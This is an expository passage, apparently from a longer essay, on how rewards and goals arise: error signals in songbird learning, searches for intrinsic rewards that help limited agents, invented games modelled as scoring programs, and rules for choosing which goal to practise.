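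One possible explanation is that the brain releases dopamine in two ways. Midbrain neurons release it when they fire, but Qi found another route that starts in HVC, a forebrain region that controls the timing of song. HVC activates cells in the basal ganglia that release acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, which triggers dopamine release from nearby nerve endings. Blocking the acetylcholine receptors reduced the dopamine increase during singing and slowed learning. However, acetylcholine did not follow changes in quality from one rendition to the next, so it seems to support practice without indicating how well the bird sang.

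Many of the midbrain neurons that Gadagkar and colleagues recorded changed their firing when the birds moved. Movement cannot explain why 17 neurons responded to errors, because the distortion did not alter the birds' movements. Most of the other neurons did not respond to errors. Dopamine is also associated with the vigour of movement, so Kasdin and colleagues adjusted for the loudness of each syllable. This did not significantly change the dopamine response to quality.

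Even the part of the signal that resembles a prediction error may be more than a single number. Dopamine neurons do not all respond alike, and neuroscientists have proposed that different neurons signal errors about different aspects of a situation. A singing bird could then get separate corrections for pitch and timing, rather than a single score for whether an attempt was better or worse than usual. The results from juveniles do not settle this, because each optical fibre measured the combined dopamine release around it.

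Learning from a single score can also leave an agent stuck with a mediocre song that any small change makes worse. In *Dual pathway architecture in songbirds enables robust sensorimotor learning*, Sankar, Suryawanshi and colleagues (2026) simulated a bird with two learning systems. One learns from reward by trial and error, while the other slowly strengthens connections between neurons that are active together and takes over control of the song. The combination found the best song more reliably than standard reinforcement learning did, and its songs sometimes got worse before they improved, as real songs do. Reward may therefore only partly explain how birds learn, even when they practice.

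### How a remembered song could produce an error signal

To calculate a prediction error, the bird needs a measure of how good a rendition was. Kasdin and colleagues note that nobody knows how the brain stores the tutor's song or compares new attempts with it. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that one circuit does both. They released a preprint in 2025, and *eLife* published the paper with reviews in September 2026.

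The simulated circuit represents the parts of the forebrain that process sound. Its main neurons are excitatory, meaning they make other neurons more active. In three of the four versions, they connect to inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active. The circuit receives the sound of the song, along with a timing signal from HVC, a brain region where different neurons fire at different moments of the song. In the version that best matched real birds, learning works as follows.

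1. The young bird hears his tutor. The sound activates some of the excitatory neurons, while the timing signal marks the current moment in the song.
2. Connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons grow stronger when both are active together. This is called Hebbian learning. It requires no reward, because each connection depends only on the two neurons it joins.
3. After many repetitions, the circuit produces at each moment the pattern of inhibition that cancels the tutor's sound. The tutor's song now causes little activity.
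4. When the bird later practises, the timing signal brings back the same inhibition, but the sound now comes from his own voice. A good match cancels out, and a poor match leaves some neurons active.
5. The remaining activity serves as the error. Its average, with a minus sign in front, becomes the reward for trial-and-error learning.

A simplified example with three neurons and one note shows the arithmetic.

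| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation from the tutor's note | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Inhibition learned for that moment | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Excitation from the bird's attempt | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Activity left over | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The average activity left over is 2, so the reward is −2. A perfect copy would leave no activity and receive a reward of 0, the highest possible.

At the start of training, the simulated circuit is least active when there is no sound, so a bird rewarded for low activity would do best to stay silent. Training makes the circuit more sensitive to wrong sounds. It also moves the point of least activity from silence towards the tutor's song, but more slowly.

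Gong and colleagues trained four versions of the circuit on recordings of real zebra finch songs, each allowing different connections to change. To choose between them, the team compared the simulations with images of neural activity in adult males that heard their songs normally, heard bursts of noise over them, or could no longer hear. The version in which connections to and from inhibitory neurons could change matched best. It also worked when HVC had only sparse connections to the auditory areas, as it does in real birds.

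The final test was whether the error signal could teach a song. A simple reinforcement learning agent built syllables by mixing basic sound patterns, with one circuit's error signal as its only feedback. With three of the four circuits, the agent learned to match every syllable within 2,500 trials. With the fourth, it matched only some, because that circuit's average activity hardly changed when the song was wrong.

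The reviewers of *Correctness is its own reward* liked the central idea but questioned how much the simulations explain. One pointed out that a good match with the data does not show why connections both to and from inhibitory neurons need to change, and suggested testing each on its own. The same reviewer noted that the learning agent uses only the average of the circuit's detailed error pattern, although the full pattern might indicate which part of a note was wrong. The reviewer also thought the agent demonstrated that the signal is sufficient for learning, but did not consider it a model of how finches learn.

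Another weakness of the comparison with real birds is that the model describes what happens in a juvenile's brain while he listens to his tutor, but the recordings come from adults that had finished learning. The recordings support the claim that adult finches have neurons that respond to errors in this way, but they are much weaker evidence that those responses developed through cancelling the tutor's song. Recording the same neurons before, during and after tutoring would be a more direct test, since the model predicts that their response to the tutor's song will shrink.

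### Where the standard comes from

One interpretation is that zebra finches learn song by ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, similarity to the tutor's song. Researchers can record the tutor's song before the juvenile starts practising, so they can test this interpretation's predictions. It explains why the juvenile's song gradually approaches the tutor's, why dopamine depends on recent performance, and why birds improve more slowly when drugs block dopamine receptors.

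On the other reading, this account leaves out the most interesting step, which is how a sound the bird once heard became a standard for his own voice. Two males with different tutors work towards different songs, and the reward model takes each target as given. Its defenders can reply, as they do about hunger, that every bird follows the same rule of matching the song he memorised, so the reward function is fixed if the state includes that memory. That is formally correct, but it does not explain that step. In Gong and colleagues' model, the standard forms without reward, because neurons were active together, and reward learning begins only when the bird tries to meet it.

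If that model is right, the bird's goal and its evaluator are the same set of connections. Evaluation then takes little computation, because the brain does not have to look up a separate recording of the tutor after each attempt. But this arrangement also limits the bird to one standard, and it cannot memorise a new song once the early period has passed. Adults can still make small adjustments. If bursts of noise follow every high-pitched version of a syllable, they learn within hours to sing that syllable lower.

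The model also assumes that the young bird learns to cancel his tutor's song and not the other sounds around him. Inborn preferences probably help determine what he copies. *Mind the gap* (Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2016) describes zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches, so the rhythm appears to be inborn. The researchers also found neurons in the auditory cortex that registered those gaps and, during the learning period, responded selectively to zebra finch song.

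## A short-sighted simulated agent that does better with a different reward

A simulated agent gets its reward from a designer, as a zebra finch gets his standard from a tutor. In 2010 the computer scientists Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg and the psychologist Richard Lewis argued that the obvious choice, rewarding exactly what the designer wants, is often a mistake. An agent meant to find food, for example, would get 1 for food and 0 for everything else. If it cannot plan far ahead or remember much, it may find more food when something else is also rewarding.

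### Food beyond the horizon

The same agent looks only two steps ahead in the five-cell corridor, with food in the last cell. It starts in cell 1, knows the layout and chooses at random when left and right look equally good. This time it also gets an internal reward of 0.1 for entering a cell for the first time. With a discount of 0.9, its two-step forecasts are as follows.

| Agent's position | Food only: left | Food only: right | With bonus: left | With bonus: right |
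|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Without the bonus, the agent rates its actions equally until it reaches cell 3 by chance. If walking into the wall leaves it where it is, the whole trip takes 8 steps on average, instead of the 4 it takes with the bonus. The gap widens quickly with distance. In a corridor of 101 cells, the trip takes about 9,700 steps on average without the bonus and 100 with it.

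The designer does not care about new cells. The bonus helps only because the agent cannot see the food from where it starts.

### Searching for a reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the choice of reward as a search. The agent learns from an inner reward, while a separate outer measure scores its whole lifetime. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average score on the outer measure:

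optimal reward = the *r* in *R* that maximises the average of *F*(*h*), where *h* is a lifetime of agent *A* using *r* in an environment drawn from *P*

- *A* is the agent, including its learning method and its limits.
- *R* is the set of inner rewards under consideration.
- *P* gives the probability of each environment the agent might face.
- *h* is the history of everything the agent observes and does in one lifetime.
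- *F* is the outer measure. For an engineer it is the designer's aim, and in evolution it is reproductive success.

In the corridor, *F* could be minus the number of steps to the food, and *R* could contain two rewards, one with the bonus and one without. The search tries the agent with each reward and keeps the one with the bonus, because the agent's average score is −4 with the bonus and −8 without it.

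*R* always includes the reward that copies the outer measure, so the optimal reward does at least as well as that one on average. Whether it does better depends on both the agent and the environment, because a bonus that helps a two-step planner is useless to one that looks far enough ahead to find the food from the start.

### Limits on planning, perception and learning

Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this in five experiments in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). The first used a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two. The designer wanted the agent to eat as many worms as possible.

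A bonus for unvisited cells would soon run out here, and the agent has to keep searching all its life. Sorg and colleagues therefore rewarded actions that the agent had not taken recently:

inner reward = *a* × (1 if the agent has just eaten, 0 if not) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The search found the weights *a* and *b* separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9 steps. At depth 0 the agent acted randomly, so no reward could help. At depths between 0 and 8, the inner reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. At depth 8 or more the agent could always foresee the worm, and no inner reward did better than the designer's.

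Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this last result holds in general. An agent without limits finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it has, so if it has the designer's reward, it does what is best for the designer. They did not prove this for every kind of agent and environment, but the argument seems sound if "without limits" includes knowing everything relevant about the environment.

In the next three experiments, the agent could plan ahead without limit but represented the world poorly. The scores are meals per 1,000 steps.

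| Limit on the agent | What the inner reward added | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best inner reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm from a distance or remember where it has looked | A bonus for actions not taken recently | 6.0 | 0.0086 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Cannot tell apart two cells in a dark room | A penalty where its predictions fail, and a small bonus for rarely tried actions | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
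| Ignores that a fan blows it away from the food | The same penalty and bonus | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, the agent with the designer's reward did far worse than one acting at random. Its model of the world predicted food wherever it had eaten before, so it got stuck while the worm was in another corridor. The best inner reward gave a weight of 0.989 to neglected actions and only 0.147 to eating. In the dark room, the agent with the designer's reward kept going in and coming out on the same side, because it expected to sometimes come out on the other. With a penalty for bad predictions, the agent took the longer route around the room.

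The fifth experiment used a standard test called Acrobot, in which the agent learns to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line. The designer's reward was −1 for every step, and the best inner reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. This inner reward sped up learning at every level of detail in the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

These results depend on well-chosen candidates, because Sorg and colleagues knew each agent's weakness and included rewards likely to correct it. They also compared each inner reward with a conventional agent, since finding the best possible agent within the same limits is intractable. A conventional agent with better settings might have achieved some of the same gains. Where a designer can remove the limit, doing so may be better than changing the reward. The reference agent in the first row, which kept track of where it had already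 looked, ate about 55% more than the agent with the best inner reward.

### Why evolution might reward play

Singh and colleagues use the same framework to explain why animals explore and play. They conclude that these motives are inborn, like hunger, rather than learned because exploring has led to food or safety in the past, as an older view held. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring brings such benefits. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Singh and colleagues ask why evolution would favour these motives.

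Their simulated environment was a grid of 36 cells with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners varied between lives. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could directly improve its score.

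The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In the version with the delay, the best one gave 0.3 or 0.5 for eating, depending on the boxes, and −0.05 for most steps spent hungry, but only −0.01 when a box was half open. That small difference made the agent play with empty boxes, so when food appeared, it already knew the way to the boxes and how to open them. The reward reflected what was true in every life, that opening boxes comes before eating, and each agent learned for itself where its own boxes were. Some other rewards led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents ate less.

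Singh and colleagues infer that intrinsic and extrinsic motives differ only by degree. Childhood play contributes to reproduction much less directly than sex does, but both only tend to lead to it. On this view, evolution makes an activity rewarding if the reward helps a learning animal succeed across many environments, however indirect the connection. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom they quote, similarly concluded that an animal that fully understood the world would do best with the single goal of having as many descendants as possible, while one without that understanding can benefit from wanting food and sex for their own sake.

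The simulation shows that selection could favour a reward for play, but not that play evolved this way, and the researchers had deliberately included rewards for handling boxes among the candidates. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) identifies a deeper gap in theories that trace rewards to set points, which is that they leave the origin of the set points to evolution. A full account of goals would then have to explain the evolutionary process itself. Singh and colleagues' framework does not fill that gap, because it takes the measure of fitness as given.

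### The price of the search

Singh and colleagues averaged their results over 200 simulated lifetimes. If they ran that many for each of the 54,000 rewards, the search took nearly 11 million lifetimes for an agent in a 36-cell grid. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the early results "weak mitigation" because they show only that helpful rewards exist. A designer also has to find one, and could have used the computation spent on the search for a better planner instead. The search is easier to justify when many agents will use the result, as every member of a species uses what evolution has found.

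Sorg and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that a reward can work well outside the environment it was tuned for. The reward tuned for the dark room scored 78.2 in the environment with the fan, close to the 80.6 scored by the reward tuned for the fan environment. Rounding the reward's weights also made little difference.

Metoyer (2026) ran a harder test in the preprint *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. The agents had to find keys and open doors in a simulated set of rooms. Their inner reward used the drive-reduction rule from models of hunger, with "needs" for seeing new views, picking things up, putting them down and opening or closing doors and boxes. The search for a reward took 1,560 training runs on two tasks. On a third task that the search had not included, agents with the selected reward succeeded in 46% of attempts on average over training, compared with 0.4% for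 agents with the task reward alone. Agents with a hand-designed reward tied to the right key and the locked door succeeded in 77%.

Metoyer then went back to one of the original tasks and added an action that instantly satisfied every need. The average success rate fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents had achieved on that task without any inner reward. The agents collected almost all the inner reward available in each attempt but usually failed the task. The search could not have ruled out rewards with this weakness, because none of its environments offered the shortcut. Animals' appetite for saccharin may be a similar failure.

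*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing rewards by a separate validation score to avoid rewards that work only in the training environments. This method would detect a shortcut only if the validation environments contained it.

A more cautious approach is to allow only extra rewards that leave the best possible behaviour unchanged. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends a method with this guarantee to rewards such as curiosity. But the guarantee covers only the best possible behaviour, which a limited agent may never reach. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of such rewards also fades as the agent learns, whereas the worm-eating agent has to keep exploring for life. Rewards that can permanently correct an agent's behaviour also risk making it permanently worse.

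### Rewards that change during a lifetime

In all these experiments, the search for a reward ends before the agent starts running. The agent is then an ordinary reinforcement learner with a fixed reward rule that differs from the designer's aim. Other methods adjust the reward while the agent is running. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) repeatedly changed the reward's parameters in small steps that seemed to improve the designer's score. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), that method works only for agents that plan by looking ahead. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly, and adjusted the reward while the agent was learning a single task.

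Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to produce the reward from everything that had happened so far in the agent's life. In one environment, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B at most 0, and C at least 0, with the exact values changing from one life to the next. The trained network rewarded new agents for trying A and C in the first few episodes and then for returning to whichever was better. In another environment, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent for choosing the object it currently favoured, which made the agent less fixed on that object and quicker to adapt.

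The network also helped agents that moved differently or used another learning algorithm, because it rewarded outcomes rather than particular actions. When the movements and algorithm stayed the same, a rival method that passed on a ready-made policy did better, because its agents did not have to start from random behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe the reward as knowledge of what to do and the policy as knowledge of how to do it.

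The network's parameters were fixed before a new agent used it. As with hunger, the reward rule is therefore still fixed if the state includes enough information, which here means the agent's whole history. The network's training also depended on the designer's reward, which determined what counted as an improvement.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, removed the designer's task from this stage. Language models wrote reward functions as short programs, and a new agent trained on each. A reward survived to the next generation only if its own agent scored at least as well on it as every other agent in the population, and better than random behaviour. In a simple card environment, the researchers then trained a controller to switch between 15 of the surviving agents' policies on ten tasks not used in the evolution. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller usually did better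 than agents that had trained on the task from scratch for 20,000. Those 10,000 episodes do not include the training that produced the 15 policies, so the method saves computation only if the policies are reused on enough later tasks.

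## Adults and children inventing games

People often set goals for themselves, whereas the simulated agents all received their reward rules from a designer, a search procedure or a language model. Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. Davidson, Todd and colleagues use his project in *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025) to illustrate how odd and specific these goals can be. They propose that such a goal is like a small computer program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score.

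### A game as a program

Davidson and colleagues collected goals that people had made up by building a simulated bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture, and asking online participants to invent a game to play there. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and include a scoring system. Participants could explore the room first and revise their game after playing it. The researchers removed duplicates, games that broke the rules and a few that were unclear or too complex, which left 98 games.

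They then translated each description by hand into a programming language. They began with a standard language for classical planning, but participants kept describing things it could not express, so the researchers extended it. Every program has to define what the player does and how the game is scored. It can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. In simplified form, a program for throwing balls into a bin might look like this:

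```
SETUP   the bin stays near the rug throughout the game
THROW   1. at some moment, the player is holding a ball
        2. then the ball keeps moving while nobody holds it
        3. then the ball is still, and it is in the bin
END     after 30 seconds
SCORE   1 point for each completed THROW
```

A second program, the interpreter, reads a recording of someone playing and checks it against these conditions in order.

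| Seconds | What happens | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The player puts the bin near the rug | Setup complete | 0 |
| 5 | The player picks up a ball | Condition 1 met | 0 |
| 6 | The ball flies through the air | Condition 2 met | 0 |
| 8 | The ball comes to rest in the bin | Condition 3 met | 1 |
| 13 | The player picks up a second ball | Condition 1 met | 1 |
| 14 | The ball flies through the air | Condition 2 met | 1 |
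| 16 | The ball comes to rest on the rug | Condition 3 not met | 1 |
| 20 | The player picks the ball up again | Condition 1 met | 1 |
| 25 | The player places it in the bin by hand | Condition 2 not met | 1 |

The final score is 1, although two balls are in the bin. A reward for the state "a ball is in the bin" would also have counted the second ball, which the player never threw in. The program doesn't count that ball because its conditions apply to a sequence of events. To check them, the interpreter needs to store only which condition each ball has reached, not the whole recording.

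Small changes to a program produce new games. One participant's game required the ball to touch a wall and then return to the player. Another gave 10 points for each stack that had, from bottom to top, a bridge block, a flat block, a tall cylinder, a cube and a pyramid.

### Common parts and rare ones

Representing the games as programs let Davidson and colleagues count their parts. They defined a structure as a condition together with its timing, regardless of the object involved. "At some moment, the player is holding a ball" and "at some moment, the player is holding a block" are the same structure. The 98 games contained 126 different structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and the top three are the three conditions of the throwing game. Another 63 structures appeared only once. Two of these were in one participant's game, which involved throwing a block from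 the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

This suggests a way to invent goals with little computation. Someone who already has the parts for "throw", "stack" and "in the bin" can make a new game by recombining them, perhaps with one unusual addition. Each participant supplied only one game, though, so the counts show that different people use the same parts but not whether any one person reuses them.

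People also ruled out impractical games without being told to. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls or throwing the laptop. One participant who chose a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, because it would not fit inside.

The counts depend on how Davidson and colleagues translated the game descriptions into programs. They revised the language as they translated, so a different team might have divided the same descriptions into different parts. They acknowledge that the process was somewhat arbitrary and probably lost some details. They also selected goals that suit programs, since they required a scoring system and excluded games that needed too much interpretation. They defend the scoring requirement by arguing that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement, but admit that it is not obvious how to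 write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school.

The results show that programs can describe many playful goals in detail, but they are weaker evidence that people mentally represent goals as programs. A participant might have remembered a game as a sentence or a mental picture and worked out the details only when asked for rules.

### Generating new games

Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates games. It has to distinguish sensible games from the far larger number of programs that are grammatical but make no sense.

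1. The model describes each game with 89 numbers between 0 and 1. Some measure the program's size or detect redundant conditions. Others measure how well its parts fit together, or whether anyone in 382 recordings of play ever met conditions like those in the game.
2. It makes 1,024 damaged copies of each human game, 100,352 in all. For each copy, it deletes a random part of the program and grows a random replacement that obeys the grammar. The result might be an instruction to put the desk in a chair.
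3. It learns a weight for each of the 89 numbers. A game's fitness is the sum of its numbers multiplied by their weights, and training adjusts the weights so that human games score higher than damaged ones.
4. It writes 1,024 random programs and keeps up to 128 of them as a starting population. None of the human games is included.
5. It sorts programs into 2,000 cells according to the kinds of activity they contain, how many activities there are and whether there is a setup.
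6. It repeatedly picks a stored game and changes it at random or combines it with another. The new game enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it is fitter than the game already there.

Training in step 3 tries to increase the human game's share of the following total, where *e* is about 2.718:

share = *e*^(fitness of human game) / (*e*^(fitness of human game) + sum of *e*^(fitness of each damaged game))

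Suppose the human game has a fitness of 3 and two damaged copies have 2 and 1. The human game's softmax share is 67%. Lowering the better copy from 2 to 1 raises that share to 79%, while lowering the worse copy from 1 to 0 raises it only to 71%. Training therefore concentrates on the damaged games that look most like real ones.

The cells in step 5 prevent the search from filling up with versions of one very fit game. The search filled all 2,000 cells, and half of the resulting games were fitter than the median human game. But that is a weak test, because the model had optimised the same fitness score. Some games with high fitness scores were also strange. In one, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every ball that lands in the bin, so someone who wanted a high score would not throw the balls at all.

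Davidson and colleagues are committed to the idea that a learned measure can judge the quality of goals, but much less to this search procedure, which they don't intend as a description of how people think. They do think some of the model's ingredients correspond to human abilities. The model did substantially worse without the measures of physical feasibility or coherence, or without the ability to combine two games. But it leaves out people's limited resources, which might make short goals easier to invent or keep in mind, and higher-level reasons for preferring one goal to another, such as curiosity or learning progress.

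### How people rated the games

A new group of 100 people rated 30 human games, 30 "matched" games that the model had produced in the same cells, and 30 "unmatched" games that it had produced in cells with no human game. The raters did not know where the games came from. The 98 human games occupied 47 of the 2,000 cells, so most of the model's output was unmatched.

The differences below are on the statistical model's scale, not the five-point rating scale. A positive number means raters scored human games higher.

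| Quality | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant. Unmatched games did significantly worse than both on every quality in the table except creativity. The model can therefore write convincing games of the kinds people had already invented, but it is less successful with new kinds.

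Davidson and colleagues checked which recorded actions counted towards each game, and only 7 of the 30 matched pairs shared more than half of them, so the matched games were not just copies. The absence of a significant difference does not prove that the two groups are equally good. For human-likeness, the standard error was 0.27, so the data are compatible with a gap of about 0.7, roughly half the gap for unmatched games. Agreement between raters was also fairly low.

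Two features of the test may have helped the model. First, raters read descriptions that the language model GPT-4 had written from the programs, which may have hidden some awkwardness. GPT-4 also described the human games, so this would not have favoured the model directly, but it could have made all the games seem more alike. Second, the researchers dropped the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness from the analysis to make the groups more comparable. The unmatched group might have done even worse with those games included.

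Games with higher fitness seemed more understandable, more fun to play and more human-like, but also less creative. Davidson and colleagues suspect the fitness measure favours typical games. If so, it captures what people's games have in common better than what makes some of them original.

### Children who take the long way round

Davidson and colleagues asked adults to describe goals. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, looked at what children do when they can play. In the main experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds each did two tasks. In one, they could take a pencil from a cup on a low desk or reach for one stuck to the wall, sometimes so high that they had to jump. In the other, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet, and the children were free to walk straight to it.

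The experimenter introduced one task as a request for help and the other as a game in which the child tried to get the object. When asked for help, 31 of the 38 children took the easy option, but when invited to play, 25 of the 38 did something harder than necessary.

| | Costly action when helping | Costly action when playing |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |

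Most of the effect came from the stickers. The difference for pencils was in the same direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because pencils on a wall tempt even children who are trying to help.

The children who chose a harder option did not behave randomly. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a detour to the stickers stayed on the spiral. Some added challenges the experimenters had not planned. One child walked the spiral backwards, and another went round five times.

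Chu and Schulz then tested whether children would also choose a harder search. In one task, a ball was either in a single drawer or in one of 12 drawers on the other side of the room. If both sides are equally likely, a child will open an average of 4.25 drawers to find the ball when starting with the single drawer, and 9.75 when starting with the 12. A second task used toys with two and eight buttons. Each of two experiments included 40 four- and five-year-olds. When the children needed the ball or the right button for another toy, 9 started with the larger set in the first experiment and 10 in the second. When the experimenter offered a game of hide-and-seek, 24 and 30 did. Most of these children said that the smaller set would be easier, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

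However, the two questions were not quite equivalent, because children who needed the ball had to decide where to look first, while those playing hide-and-seek chose which set to play with. Hide-and-seek with a single drawer is barely a game, so a child might choose 12 drawers just to have something to search. This still supports the idea that children want some difficulty in play, but not that they would accept any amount of extra effort. The first experiment's result of 24 out of 40 was also not significantly different from chance. Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set in both situations, possibly because they did not yet understand that it would take longer to search.

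Another concern is that children may have been responding to the word "play" or "game". Chu and Schulz think other wording would produce similar behaviour, but they did not test this. In *Fun isn't easy*, Chu, Goddu and colleagues found a related difference within games. Children chose harder options when "playing for fun" than when "trying to win".

### Free choice of goals, efficient pursuit

Chu and Schulz call this behaviour conditionally rational because the child adopts a goal that may make no practical sense and then pursues it efficiently. Pretend play follows the same pattern. In an experiment Gershman cites, two-year-olds watched someone squirt imaginary toothpaste on one of two toy pigs, and then cleaned that pig, although neither was dirty. Adults pursue similar goals in earnest. Bruce Masters, for example, set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

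Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024) argue in *In praise of folly* that even foolish or impossible goals are useful because they give structure to thinking. For example, a child might decide to cross the dining room without touching the floor. The goal helps her see which facts matter, such as the distance between the chairs and whether the table will hold her, and reject bad plans before trying them. A goal like "think of something new" wouldn't help her do either. If she discovers that a cushion works as a stepping stone, she can use that idea later for something else, and other people can copy it without sharing her goal.

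Gershman suggests a different explanation for the pencil and sticker results, which is that children choose goals with less predictable outcomes because these teach them more about their own abilities. A child who jumps for a pencil finds out how high she can jump. Chu and Schulz doubt that learning explains all such play, because children also make things difficult for themselves when they already have the skills they need. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, because they did not measure whether the children learned anything or had new ideas as a result.

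Neither explanation requires people to reconsider their goals at every step. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that persistence can be useful even though it often looks irrational, because it saves limited mental resources, protects a goal from distractions and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate reward. A child who has decided to follow the spiral can concentrate on the next dot instead of repeatedly comparing the spiral with the direct route.

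### Rewards that people write for themselves

A simple reward model of the sticker task rewards the child for getting the stickers and subtracts a penalty for each step. Suppose the stickers are worth 10, the penalty is 1 per step, the direct route takes 3 steps and the spiral takes 20. The direct route then scores 7 and the spiral −10, so the model correctly predicts what children do when asked to help, but not what most of them do in play. For the spiral to score higher, a modeller has to add a bonus of more than 17 for following it. The modeller would then need a different bonus for the child who walked backwards, and another for the one who went round five times.

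If researchers choose the bonuses after watching each child, the bonuses can't predict what the child will do. Conditional rationality has a similar weakness, because almost any route is efficient for some imaginable goal. Chu and Schulz reduced this problem by building obvious challenges into the room. They also asked people who did not know the hypothesis to judge how closely the children kept to the direct reach or the spiral. But Chu and Schulz acknowledge that they could not observe the children's goals directly, and that a child might have added rules that nobody noticed. The children's freedom was also limited, because the experimenter told them what to get and had laid out the spiral in advance.

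Participants in Davidson and colleagues' study stated their goals in words, which makes the scoring rules easier to identify. Representing goals as explicit programs might also help explain how people infer one another's goals. But each program still produces a number, which Davidson and colleagues call a reward. The 98 games are not counterexamples to the reward hypothesis, because a modeller can add the missing information to the state, as with hunger. Here, that information is which conditions each ball has met.

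These rewards are different because the player wrote them and could change them. A participant who tried a game and found it too easy could move the bin further away or award fewer points. The reward function for the original game would then no longer describe what that person was trying to do. A single fixed reward for the whole session would also have to cover the decision to revise the game, and the 98 programs contain no rule for that.

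## Choosing which goal to practise

People can think of far more games, projects and skills than they have time to practise. If nothing outside an agent ranks its goals, the agent needs its own way to divide its time among them. Ideally, it would choose the goals that will teach it the most. But as Ten, Kaushik and colleagues point out in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), the best division of time depends heavily on how quickly each skill will improve with practice, which learners do not know in advance. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore proposed simpler rules.

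### Success, novelty, progress and surprise

An agent that always chose the goal it achieves most often would only repeat what it can already do, although Molinaro and Collins cite evidence that people tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded. If the agent instead chose the goal it fails at most often, it would get stuck on anything impossible.

An agent that follows novelty chooses goals it has rarely tried. Like the bonus for new cells in the corridor, this helps when external rewards are rare. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) gives the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player scores only by finding objects or reaching the exit of a room. But novelty leads an agent to try every goal, whether or not it can improve with practice.

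Learning progress is the rate at which performance on a goal improves. It is close to zero for goals the agent has mastered and for impossible ones, so an agent that chooses goals by learning progress avoids both. However, the agent has to practise a goal for a while before it can measure any improvement.

Gershman proposed another rule, expected prediction error, in 2025 and revised it in 2026. The rule scores a goal by how much better the agent could do than it currently expects. The example below compares the four rules without discounting, so a goal's value is the chance of achieving it.

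| | Mastered goal | Learnable goal | Impossible goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts so far | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Earlier success rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Present success rate, and the agent's estimate of value | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| True value | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Score for current success** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Score for novelty (1 ÷ attempts)** | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **Score for learning progress** | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
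| **Score for expected prediction error** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose an agent can practise a goal it has mastered, a goal it can learn, or an impossible goal. An agent that chooses by current success repeats the mastered goal, and one that chooses by novelty tries the impossible goal next. An agent that chooses by either learning progress or expected prediction error practises the learnable goal.

### Adding up future prediction errors

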